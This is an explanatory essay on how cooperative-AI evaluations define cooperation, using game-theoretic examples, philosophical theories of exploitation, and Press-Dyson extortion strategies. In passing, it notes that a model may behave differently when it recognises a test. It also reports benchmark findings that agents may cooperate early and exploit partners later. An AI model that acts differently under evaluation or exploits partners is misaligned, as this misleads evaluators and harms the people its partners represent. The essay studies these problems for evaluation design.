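# Definitions of cooperation for evaluating cooperative AI, and whether exploitation counts as cooperation

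## What an evaluation of cooperation measures, and why the definition matters

Cooperative AI is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how agents, whether people or machines, can do better together than apart. Researchers evaluate AI systems by putting them into games, markets and simulated societies and scoring how well they cooperate. Each score depends on a definition of cooperation, and researchers use several. The choice of definition often makes little difference, but it matters a lot when two AI agents complete a task together and both come out ahead, with one keeping nearly all the gain. Under some definitions the two agents cooperated, but under others they did not if the agent that did well was exploiting its partner, meaning that it took unfair advantage of it.

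AI agents already make deals in which one side does better than the other. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran among its staff in December 2025. Claude models traded 69 employees' belongings, with no human intervention once trading began. In the run whose deals the staff honoured, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model as their agent. Across all the runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model got $38 for it. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the averages were 4.05 for the stronger model's deals and 4.06 for the weaker one's.

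This market went well if we count closed deals, but it is harder to say whether it went well for the people with the weaker agent. A worse price isn't necessarily unfair, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs preferred what the weaker model got them.

### The aim of cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the field's agenda. It describes problems of cooperation as those in which agents seek ways to "jointly improve their welfare" but cannot easily do so. In one example, a car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and another driver would make room, but only if the car will keep moving and not settle in the gap. A larger example is pandemic preparedness, where every country would gain from shared surveillance and vaccine research but each has reasons to hold back. The paper takes the agents' basic preferences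 as given. Cooperative AI starts from several parties who want different things, while the neighbouring field of AI alignment tries to make one machine's preferences match its user's.

Dafoe and colleagues asked for a technically precise scope for "cooperative AI" because the term might otherwise blur into "trustworthy AI" or "beneficial AI". They thought the problem of improving joint welfare was fairly unambiguous once the situation and the agents were specified. That is partly true, but it leaves open how the gain is divided. Joint welfare may rise because every party gains, or because one party gains more than another loses. In their pandemic example, fairness matters as a means, because governments may have to agree on a fair enough division of the investment before any of them will pay.

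They also distinguish two perspectives on a cooperation problem. The individual perspective is concerned with how one agent can achieve its own goals among others, while the planner perspective is concerned with raising some measure of social welfare across the whole population. A deal can rank differently under the two perspectives, because an agent that takes a larger share of a fixed gain does better for itself without increasing the total.

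Later attempts at a definition have not converged. Tilli (2024), in *Cooperative AI*, lists six descriptions of the field that she had collected before joining the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field. She concluded that people working in the field had not agreed on a single definition. She found it most useful to define "cooperative intelligence" as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many partners. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the foundation's curriculum, calls a formal definition of a cooperative agent "tricky" and an ongoing area of research, then asks learners to try writing one.

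The same unit asks learners whether they would choose an AI assistant that always puts the common good first or one that puts them first. It suggests that most people and most companies would prefer an assistant that negotiates good deals for them. So there is commercial pressure to build agents that get the larger share. Whether an evaluation rewards, punishes or ignores getting the larger share depends on how it defines cooperation.

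### Payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

Most of the definitions draw on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. A *payoff* is a number representing how good an outcome is for one party. Parties have purely common interests when any gain for one is a gain for the others, and purely conflicting interests when any gain for one is a loss for the other. All other situations are *mixed-motive settings*, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, another unit of the curriculum, classes virtually all human dealings as mixed-motive, including those within a family or a sports team.

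Dafoe and colleagues argued that AI research had focused too much on pure conflict, in games such as chess, Go and two-player poker. By their rough count, about 10 to 15 percent of the citations of multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on situations of conflicting interest, compared with 2 percent in economics papers.

The best-known mixed-motive setting is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose whether to "cooperate" or "defect", and neither can bind the other to a choice. Each cell of the table gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

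| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives a higher payoff either way, and the same is true for the column player, so two players who each maximize their own payoff will both defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

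Both players would still prefer 3 to 1, so moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore also a *social dilemma*, in which each party gains by not contributing, though all do better if all contribute.

Researchers still build tests on this game. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a version with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, along with three other social dilemmas. All six language models they tested defected consistently when the games were played once with nothing added. They then added devices such as repeated play, or contracts under which players pay each other for cooperating. A device met their standard if it lets rational players reach outcomes that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

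Not every mixed-motive setting is a social dilemma. In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky. If they attend the same concert, the friend who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they split up, both get 0. Neither gains by staying away from the other, so they disagree only about which concert to attend, and therefore about who gets the larger payoff. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma can't test how a definition of cooperation treats such an unequal division, because both players get the same payoff in the only outcome where both cooperate.

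### The joint job

Suppose two agents, A and B, can take on a job together. The job yields 100 and costs 40 in labour, which leaves 60 to divide. Otherwise, each works alone and nets 10. That 10 is each agent's *outside option*, what a party gets if there is no joint activity. The *joint surplus* is how much more the parties net together than the sum of their outside options, here 60 − 20 = 40.

The job can go four ways:

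- **EVEN.** Each agent receives 50 and bears 20 of the labour. Each nets 30.
- **LOPSIDED.** A receives 58 and bears 10 of the labour, while B receives 42 and bears 30. A nets 48 and B nets 12.
- **LOSS.** A misleads B about the terms, and B finds out too late. A nets 55 and B nets 5.
- **NONE.** There is no joint job, and each nets 10.

| Case | A nets | B nets | Total | A's gain over its outside option | B's gain over its outside option |
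|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN | 30 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| LOPSIDED | 48 | 12 | 60 | 38 | 2 |
| LOSS | 55 | 5 | 60 | 45 | −5 |
| NONE | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

EVEN, LOPSIDED and LOSS all total 60, so anyone who looks only at the total cannot tell them apart. EVEN and LOPSIDED are Pareto improvements on NONE, but LOSS is not, because B would have done better alone. No move among these three outcomes is a Pareto improvement. Going from LOPSIDED to EVEN, for example, would help B but leave A 18 worse off.

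In LOPSIDED, most of the inequality comes from the labour. A is paid 58 and B is paid 42, but B does three quarters of the work. Once the labour is subtracted, A holds 38 of the 40 units of joint surplus. An evaluator who recorded payments but not effort would see an ordinary difference between partners and miss most of the inequality.

### Setting, partners and score

An evaluation of cooperation has three parts: a setting, which determines what the agents can do and what results from their actions; the partners; and a rule for scoring what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) separates these parts. It reports on a 2024 contest in which entrants built agents around a language model and placed them in simulated social scenes such as haggling and collective action by workers. The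 organisers call the setting the "substrate" and the partners the "background population". They ran each scene in two modes. In "resident" mode, copies of the tested agent form the majority, which tests whether their way of cooperating still works when a few outsiders behave differently. In "visitor" mode, the tested agent is in the minority and has to adapt to the others' customs.

An agent's payoff depends partly on its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that always cooperates gets 3 a round with a partner that does the same and 0 with one that always defects, though it behaves the same way in both cases. Tewolde and colleagues dealt with this by having every model play every other model.

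The definition's effect is easiest to see in the score. Smith and colleagues wanted to measure how well an agent achieves mutual gains. Comparing one party's welfare with another's is notoriously hard, so they instead designed scenes in which the available strategies fall into a cooperative set and a non-cooperative set, using prior knowledge of what counts as cooperative. The score is the share of agents in the population that play cooperative strategies together. This is a sensible way to get a number, but it means the designers decide what counts as cooperation before any agent acts. If they put "take the joint job" in the cooperative set without looking at the terms, EVEN and LOPSIDED get the same score.

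Scoring by payoffs has the same problem. According to *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of language-model agents in mixed-motive games, an agent may cooperate for several rounds only to exploit its partner later. An evaluator who looks only at the final payoff, or only at the *cooperation rate* (the share of an agent's moves labeled "cooperate"), may mistake this opportunism for goodwill.

It also matters whether a score measures an agent's capabilities or its propensities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. For example, an agent may be quite able to deceive but hardly ever do it. In the joint job, an agent in A's position might see how to arrange EVEN and still choose LOPSIDED every time, in which case it has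 the capability to divide the gain evenly but lacks the propensity. The call also distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, because few people would deploy an agent that cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma whatever its partner does.

Inferring a model's propensities from a simple game is risky. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that a model may "cooperate" only because it is not pursuing any goal competently enough to notice that defecting would give it a higher payoff. This is less of a concern for the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, which defected in the one-shot games and mostly justified their decisions, at least in part, by their own payoff. But the classic games are probably in the training data, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The foundation therefore proposes measuring narrower properties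 one at a time, such as whether an agent looks for Pareto improvements and how easily others can exploit it.

### Evaluative and non-evaluative notions

The choice of score depends partly on whether the word "cooperation" only describes behaviour or also expresses a judgement of it. Some words do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "cruel", since calling an act cruel describes it and finds fault with it. Other words only describe, such as "red", which is an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016).

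Theorists have treated "cooperation" in both ways. On a *non-evaluative notion of cooperation*, one can say that two parties cooperated without saying whether what they did was fair or good. Bank robbers can cooperate in this sense, and so can a landlord and a tenant who pays far too much. On an *evaluative notion of cooperation*, an interaction counts as cooperation only if it meets some standard of fairness or respect. ("Evaluative" here refers to a judgement of value. An evaluation, in the sense of a test, can use either notion.)

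In *Cooperation*, the philosopher Salomone-Sehr defends an evaluative notion of cooperation. He argues that people cooperate when they coordinate their activities for a common purpose and none of them undermines another's agency, for instance by coercion or exploitation. He contrasts this with the game-theoretic conception of cooperation as mutually beneficial collective activity. Exploited workers may be better off than the unemployed, so their work can meet the game-theoretic definition, but he does not count it as cooperation.

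LOPSIDED has the same structure, since B nets 12 and would otherwise have had 10. If Salomone-Sehr is right, whether A and B cooperated there depends on whether A exploited B, which we can't tell from the figures 48 and 12. A may have found the job and carried the risk that it would pay nothing, or A may simply have known that B had no better option.

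## What exploitation is

Whether A exploits B in LOPSIDED depends on what exploitation is. Philosophers disagree about that, and game theorists and biologists use the word for things that aren't necessarily wrong.

### Technical senses

In game theory and machine learning, to exploit an opponent is to play a best reply to a weakness in how it plays. A *best reply* is the strategy that scores highest against what the other player does. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors player plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, the best reply is always to play paper. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. A player that chose each move a third of the time would leave nothing to exploit. Exploiting an opponent in this way wrongs no one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*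 (2001) makes the same point about chess, where we don't condemn a player for exploiting a gap in the opponent's defence.

The technical sense also covers mixed-motive games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner always cooperates can defect and get 5 a round instead of 3. In the joint job, if B accepts any terms that leave it with more than 10, A's best reply is to offer B barely more than 10, and LOPSIDED comes close to that. If B refused anything below 30, A's best reply would be EVEN. We can work out these best replies from payoffs and strategies, without deciding what would be fair.

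Behavioural biologists use the word in yet another sense. They call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises another's. An animal exploits others if it benefits from their altruistic acts without acting altruistically itself, for example by running for cover at their alarm calls but never calling. In LOPSIDED, B does better by working with A than alone. If we treat payoffs as reproductive success, B's work is therefore not altruistic, and A does not exploit B in this sense.

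### Taking unfair advantage

In moral philosophy, to exploit someone is usually to take unfair advantage of them. Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, started from a definition he considered a platitude, that A exploits B if A benefits from a social relationship with B by taking advantage of B. Even this is disputed by Ehring (2025), who denies in *Must Exploiters Objectively Benefit from Exploitation?* that a wrongful exploiter has to end up objectively better off. But most of the dispute is about what "taking advantage" involves and when it is wrong. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argued that exploitation is not wrong by definition. He defined it as making use of a person by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which we typically think is shameful to do and degrading to suffer.

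London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, applied the moral sense of exploitation to AI systems. On their account, an exploiter steers a person's choices to materially benefit itself or a third party, without regard to the life the person wants to lead. Including third parties is useful for AI agents, since an agent that bargains for a user may pass all its gains on to that user. They allow that exploitation can happen without coercion or deception. They also mention worries that social media platforms profit from users' attention even when this damages the users' health.

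Exploitation is *harmful* if it leaves the exploited party worse off than with no interaction, and *mutually beneficial* if it leaves them better off. LOSS is harmful exploitation, and it is easy to explain why it is wrong, since A misled B and B lost as a result. If LOPSIDED is exploitation, it is the mutually beneficial kind. The Stanford encyclopedia's example of this kind is a seller who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off buying it, but the seller still seems to take unfair advantage.

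B is 2 better off in LOPSIDED than in NONE and 18 worse off than in EVEN, so B suffers harm only in comparison with a fair deal. Vrousalis gives an example with the same structure. Two people live off common land and earn 5 each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other, after which the owner gets 100 and the worker gets 6. Equal sharing would give each of them 53, so the worker is 1 better off than on the common land and 47 worse off than under equal sharing. Vrousalis points out that choosing equal sharing as the comparison requires some reason besides harm, such as fairness, rights or domination.

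### An unfair share of the gains

On most accounts, exploitation is wrong because of how the gains are divided. The simplest standard is an equal split of the joint surplus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who gains $10 an hour from the labour of a worker who needs $2 an hour to subsist. The joint surplus is $8 an hour, and at a wage of $3 the employer gets $7 of it. In LOPSIDED, A gets an even larger share, 38 of the 40 units.

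But the encyclopedia acknowledges that an equal split can't be the right standard for every case. The water saves the hiker's life, which is worth far more to her than $1,000, so she gets most of the surplus even though the seller exploits her.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer tested for exploitation by comparing the actual price with the price in a hypothetical competitive market. *Are we all exploiters?* (Ferguson 2020) describes Wertheimer's fair price as what a buyer would pay a seller if both were informed and unpressured. This test gives the right result for the hiker, because competing sellers would bring the price of water down to a few dollars. Vrousalis objects that a competitive market can itself be exploitative. He imagines a society with many women and few men, in which the women raise babies for long hours while the men work little and earn high salaries. Every market clears,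 so nobody's pay falls short of the competitive price, but the men still seem to exploit the women.

Hillel Steiner, another philosopher, traces an unfair share to an earlier injustice. *Exploitation Takes Time* treats exploitation as a form of injustice, and justice as the standard for who has a right to what. As Ferguson summarises the account, A exploits B when a prior unjust distribution of resources makes A better off and B worse off in their deal than a just one would have. So LOPSIDED is exploitation if A can dictate terms only because A stole B's tools years ago, but it may not be if B sold A the tools freely. Vrousalis objects with the case of someone who sings all summer, knowing what winter is like, and so loses any right to a share of a hard-working neighbour's stores. If the neighbour then charges an exorbitant price for food, this still looks like exploitation, though it violates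 no right.

Ferguson objects that accounts based on fair shares make nearly everyone an exploiter. His bus ticket costs $5 every day, but its value to him depends on the weather and whether he has a class to teach. He and the bus company hardly ever gain exactly equally, and usually no one can tell which of them gained more. He therefore adds a condition about the exploiter's state of mind. A exploits B only if A gains unfairly and either believes that these gains wrong B or is culpably unaware that they do.

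### Domination

Vrousalis thinks exploitation is wrong because of how one party uses power over the other. He says A exploits B when A benefits from a transaction in which A dominates B. In his main example, B is in a pit, and A could easily get B out but will do so only if B signs a sweatshop contract. We can see that this is exploitation without knowing how much either of them owns or how B got into the pit.

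A dominates B when A gets B to act for reasons that depend on A's power, and so treats B as a servant. Having power over someone isn't enough. Doctors have power over patients, but a good doctor helps a patient act for the sake of health, which is a reason that doesn't depend on the doctor's power.

This account can reverse the verdicts suggested by the shares alone. EVEN can be exploitation if the deal puts B at A's mercy. LOPSIDED need not be exploitation if B can live well on 10 and could leave at any time, since B is then not at A's mercy. Ferguson disputes that a fair deal can be exploitative. He changes the pit case so that A charges a fair price for the rescue, and then finds it hard to see any exploitation. That seems right for a one-off rescue. It is less obvious that there is no exploitation when a worker gets fair pay for years but has to obey the employer's every whim to keep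 it.

In ordinary usage, exploitation seems to involve both power and unequal shares. Ferguson, in *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, reports a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. Valdman, in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009), also combines the two, holding that the deepest wrong is extracting excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse. To apply Valdman's standard, we would need to know whether 38 of the 40 units is excessive and how bad it would be for B to fall back on 10.

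### Roemer's withdrawal test

The economist John Roemer proposed a test for exploitation that imagines a group leaving society with an equal share, per head, of society's *alienable assets*, meaning things such as machines and factories that can change hands, unlike talents. By this test, the rest of society exploits the group if the group would then be better off and the rest would be worse off. *Trade, Exploitation, and the Problem of Unequal Opportunity Costs* (Cassee 2021) notes that Roemer added a further condition in a 1982 article: the rest must also be worse off if the group leaves with only the assets it has now.

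To apply the test to the joint job, suppose the job comes with tools that neither agent can use when working alone, so the outside option of 10 is what an agent nets without tools. Suppose also that each agent would net 25 if it worked alone with half the tools. The table compares that 25 with what the agents net in each case.

| Case | Change for B if each had half the tools | Change for A if each had half the tools | Does A exploit B? |
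|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN | 30 to 25 | 30 to 25 | No |
| LOPSIDED | 12 to 25 | 48 to 25 | Yes |
| LOSS | 5 to 25 | 55 to 25 | Yes |
| NONE | 10 to 25 | 10 to 25 | No |

In LOPSIDED, B would gain 13 and A would lose 23 if B left with half the tools. Roemer's further condition also holds, because A would be back at 10 if B left with nothing. Neither exploits the other in EVEN, where both would lose by splitting up, or in NONE, where both would gain.

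Under this test, an unequal division isn't necessarily exploitative. If A netted 35 and B netted 25, B would have nothing to gain by leaving with half the tools, so A would not exploit B. The test can also find exploitation when no one forces B to accept. In one of Roemer's examples, which Vrousalis retells, two landowners can both live decently without working. One has much better land and hires the other to work it. The worker ends up better off, but the owner does no work and consumes far more. Roemer thinks this is exploitation because the land is unjustly distributed.

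Roemer defined his test for groups, and Ferguson notes that applying it to individuals, as this section does, requires reinterpreting it. The test also misses some cases, such as the pit example, where B may own as much as A. Vrousalis takes the example to show that exploitation doesn't require an unjust distribution of assets.

### The nonworseness claim

A could defend LOPSIDED by pointing out that B would otherwise have had less. This defense relies on the *nonworseness claim* that a consensual deal that benefits both parties cannot be morally worse than no deal. Wertheimer formulated this claim but rejected it. A had the right to work alone, which would have left B with 10, but B agreed to the joint job and has 12. If A may leave B with 10, the argument goes, it cannot be seriously wrong to leave B with 12.

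Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, replied that the complaint against A is that A acted unfairly, not that B failed to benefit. Fairness may require things of people who deal with each other that it doesn't require of people who keep apart. Faraci concedes that such a requirement can sound odd. For example, it would be bizarre if people were free to give nothing to charity but had to give 10 percent of their income if they gave at all. But A's case differs from charity because A and B produce the surplus together, and A keeps a part of it that in fairness belongs to B.

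A's other options also matter. A could have chosen EVEN, where the total is the same and B is better off, so A never had to choose between fairness and B's welfare. An outsider who can only allow or block LOPSIDED faces that choice, because blocking it returns B to 10. Faraci concludes that A may act wrongly even if outsiders should let the deal go ahead.

Someone who thinks that only welfare and autonomy matter morally can still accept the nonworseness claim despite this, as Faraci allows. But the claim depends on a contested moral theory, so the fact that both parties gained and agreed is not enough to clear A.

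### Whether consent removes the wrong

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, gives a different defence of deals like LOPSIDED. He assumes that an unfair deal is wrong unless something overrides its unfairness, and argues that valid consent does. His example is an old smartwatch that he could have sold online for about $75. He considered letting a neighbour have it for $20, but gave it to her instead. If people may sell their goods or labour at a fair price and may also give them away, it seems odd to say they can't validly agree to a price in between. We also accept that adults can consent to purchases that tend to leave them worse off, such as cigarettes and lottery tickets.

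B differs from someone giving a present because B would gladly have taken more. Ferguson answers that if this difference mattered, whether A wrongs B would depend on B's attitude to terms that nobody offered, which A may have no way of knowing.

If Ferguson is right, an unfair division cannot by itself make exploitation wrong. Something must also invalidate the consent, and he accepts that fraud, coercion, and pressure that disrupts a person's deliberation can do so. On his view, these are the primary wrongs, and they also explain how the exploiter gets the larger share. He defines coercion as getting someone to do something by threatening an act that is itself impermissible. Threatening to leave a drowning person in the water therefore counts as coercion, but threatening to walk away from a job negotiation usually doesn't, because employers generally have no duty to hire. Ferguson accepts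 that some sweatshop contracts are therefore unfair but not wrong.

Faraci had already criticised a similar argument, that sweatshop workers waive their employers' obligations to them by agreeing to the terms. Suppose you owe someone $100 and offer $50, and they accept because they have no way to get the rest. You still owe them $50. This case differs from the joint job because the debt already exists, so threatening to pay nothing is impermissible and, on Ferguson's definition, coercive. A owes B nothing before they start the job. Faraci would say that A comes to owe B a fair share by doing the job with B, while Ferguson would say that B can waive that claim in advance. They disagree about whether people can waive a right to fair terms when they have no way to insist on it.

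Ferguson's argument is a problem for any test based only on payoffs. Suppose two runs of the joint job both end with A on 48 and B on 12. In one, B knew the terms, had time to think and could have refused. In the other, B agreed only because A lied about how much of the labour B would have to do. On Ferguson's view, A wronged B only in the run with the lie, but both runs get the same payoff score. Checking for losses doesn't solve the problem either, because B might end up with 5 after knowingly taking a gamble. An evaluator would need a record of what A told B, what A threatened and how B came to agree.

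### Choosing a baseline

Even evaluators who judge exploitation by shares need a *baseline*, an outcome to compare with what B got. Their verdict on LOPSIDED, where B nets 12, depends on which baseline they choose.

| Baseline | What B nets at the baseline | B's 12 by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| B's actual outside option | 10 | 2 more |
| Equal split of the joint surplus | 30 | 18 less |
| Equal assets (Roemer) | 25 | 13 less |
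| Competitive price, more workers than jobs | about 10 | about 2 more |
| Competitive price, more jobs than workers | about 50 | about 38 less |

The joint job doesn't include a market, so the competitive price has to come from a hypothetical one. Suppose there are 100 agents like A, each with a job to fill, and 120 workers like B. Twenty workers will go without a partner, so they undercut the others until workers net little more than the 10 they could get alone. If there are only 80 workers, twenty jobs go unfilled, and the agents like A bid against each other until they net about 10 themselves. LOPSIDED gives B slightly more than the competitive price when there are too many workers and far less when there are too few. Anyone using Wertheimer's standard therefore has to decide which hypothetical market to compare with.

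An equal split has a different problem, because it depends on each party's *opportunity costs*, the value of what that party gives up by taking part. Cassee raises this problem against Mathias Risse and Gabriel Wollner, who hold that trade is exploitative when its terms are imposed through power and are not reciprocal. On the reading Cassee finds most plausible, terms are reciprocal when each party's net benefit is proportional to its contribution.

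In Cassee's example, two agents contribute equally to a venture that yields 8, and each could produce 1 alone. Each should get 4, a net gain of 3. One agent then gets an offer worth 3 elsewhere. To keep the net gains equal, that agent must now get 5 and the other 3, which leaves each with a net gain of 2. The agent without the offer gets 1 less than before, though its contribution hasn't changed.

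Suppose someone offers A work outside the joint job that would net it 46, while B's outside option stays at 10. The joint surplus falls from 40 to 4, and an equal split gives each agent 2 on top of its outside option. A gets 48 and B gets 12, as in LOPSIDED. The same terms that gave A nearly all the surplus before the offer now divide it equally, though B does the same work for the same pay. Cassee finds it implausible that terms should stop being exploitative just because the more powerful party has gained a better alternative.

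Ignoring opportunity costs doesn't work well either. Cassee imagines two sisters who each plough half a field they own together. One has a well-paid job, so she rents a tractor and finishes in a weekend. The other earns less, so she takes a week of unpaid leave and ploughs with a horse. If the sisters share only direct costs, the lower earner pays half the tractor's rent and bears her lost wages alone. She could avoid this by renting a tractor too, but then the ploughing may cost more in total than necessary.

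Cassee's remaining option is to use hypothetical outside options, corrected for background inequality, as Roemer does. A's new offer then doesn't stop LOPSIDED from counting as exploitation, because B would still net 25 with half the tools. But someone has to decide which inequalities to correct, such as whether to equalise talents as well as wealth, and whether to leave deserved advantages in place. Two evaluators who agree on every payoff may disagree about whether A exploits B, because one thinks A earned the better offer and the other thinks A was lucky.

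## Cooperation as a choice of move

The cooperation rate, the oldest measure of cooperation, avoids these disputes because it requires only a record of how often an agent chose the move labelled "cooperate". The same count works for groups. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of agents that cooperated in each round and the share of rounds in which each agent cooperated. Researchers still usually compare language models with people by their cooperation rates, as in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026).

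The measure gained much of its standing from research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of computer programs playing this game. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, won both. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod found that successful strategies never defected first, retaliated against defection, forgave partners who reformed, and were easy for other players to understand. He could describe all of these traits in terms of two moves, labelled "cooperate" and "defect".

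In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs justify the label "cooperate". Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list the conditions the payoffs must meet. Mutual cooperation must pay each player more than mutual defection, cooperating alone, or taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5 here. Players must also have a reason to defect, either greed (5 > 3) or fear (1 > 0). When these conditions hold, "cooperate" is the move each player wants the other to make.

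### When only one side cooperates

If the row player defects and the column player cooperates, they get 5 and 0. Going by the labels, the exploited player cooperated, the exploiter did not, and the pair did not cooperate mutually. That seems right for each player, but it doesn't settle how to score the pair. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) defines a pair's cooperation rate as the share of rounds in which both cooperate plus half the share in which only one does. Very different pairs can therefore get the same score.

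| How the pair plays | Pair's cooperation rate | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Row's average payoff | Column's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row always defects, column always cooperates | 50% | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| They take turns defecting | 50% | 0% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the rest | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 |

Counting only mutual cooperation doesn't help much. The pair at the bottom of the table would score highest even though it earns the least in total, and one-sided exploitation would still score the same as taking turns.

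Whether a study counts one-sided rounds, in which one player cooperates and the other defects, as cooperation can change its results. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) derived a formula that predicts when simple learning algorithms will mostly cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their algorithms often played one-sided rounds, swapping the roles of "traitor" and "sucker" about equally. The formula's accuracy was about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, when an outcome counted as cooperative if mutual defection filled less than half the rounds. With the same formula and simulations, accuracy fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 when mutual cooperation had to fill at least half the rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer treat the one-sided rounds as cooperative because players who alternate do better than players who always defect, but this reasoning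 works only because the roles were evenly split.

Separate cooperation rates for each agent show who defected on whom, but a high rate may reflect weakness as much as goodwill. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that gave some weight to their partner's payoffs. Agents sustained mutual cooperation when both gave enough weight, but if one cared much more than the other, the more caring agent could be systematically exploited.

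In the joint job, counting taking the job as cooperation doesn't distinguish EVEN from LOPSIDED or LOSS. Counting only doing at least half the labour does distinguish EVEN from LOPSIDED, because B then cooperates and A defects in LOPSIDED, for a cooperation rate of 50 percent. But that label already depends on a view about what each agent ought to contribute.

### Extortion strategies

An exploiter that always defects is easy to recognise from its cooperation rate. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that secure the larger share while cooperating much of the time. An *extortion strategy* consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. With the right probabilities, a player can make the long-run average scores satisfy

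own score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1)

whatever the partner does. Mutual defection pays 1, so the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always χ times its partner's gain. Press and Dyson call χ the extortion factor.

In one of their examples the factor is 3. The table lists the probabilities, with the extortioner's move first in each outcome (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| Last round | Payoffs | Probability of cooperating next | Change from last move | Own gain − 3 × partner's gain |
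|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| CD | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| DC | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| DD | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Press and Dyson's general proof uses determinants, but this case is easy to check by hand. The fourth column is the extortioner's probability of cooperating in the next round minus its last move, counted as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. These changes must average zero over a long game, because the number of switches from cooperating to defecting and the number of switches back can differ by at most one. The last column is 26 times the change in every row, so it also averages zero, which means the extortioner's average gain is three times its partner's.

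If the partner always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. The share *c* of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates must then equal 11/13 × *c* + 7/26 × (1 − *c*), which gives *c* = 7/11. The extortioner averages 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 41/11, or about 3.73. The partner averages 7/11 × 3 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 30/11 and 10/11.

The pair's cooperation rate is 82 percent, the average of 64 and 100. Together they gain 40/11 over mutual defection, which is 91 percent of the maximum of 4 that two players would gain by always cooperating. Although one player takes three quarters of the pair's gain, the result would also count as cooperative under both of Meylahn and Schäfer's criteria above, because the players cooperate together in 64 percent of rounds and never defect together.

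These figures get only slightly worse at higher factors. The rest of this table follows from Press and Dyson's formulas for the best scores at any factor, again with a partner who always cooperates.

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's cooperation rate | Pair's cooperation rate | Extortioner's score | Partner's score | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 | 100% |
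| 3 | 64% | 82% | 3.73 | 1.91 | 91% |
| 10 | 44% | 72% | 4.13 | 1.31 | 86% |
| Limit as the factor grows | 33% | 67% | 4.33 | 1 | 83% |

Tit-for-tat has factor 1 and keeps the two scores equal. At the other extreme, the partner scores no more than under mutual defection, but the pair's cooperation rate is still 67 percent.

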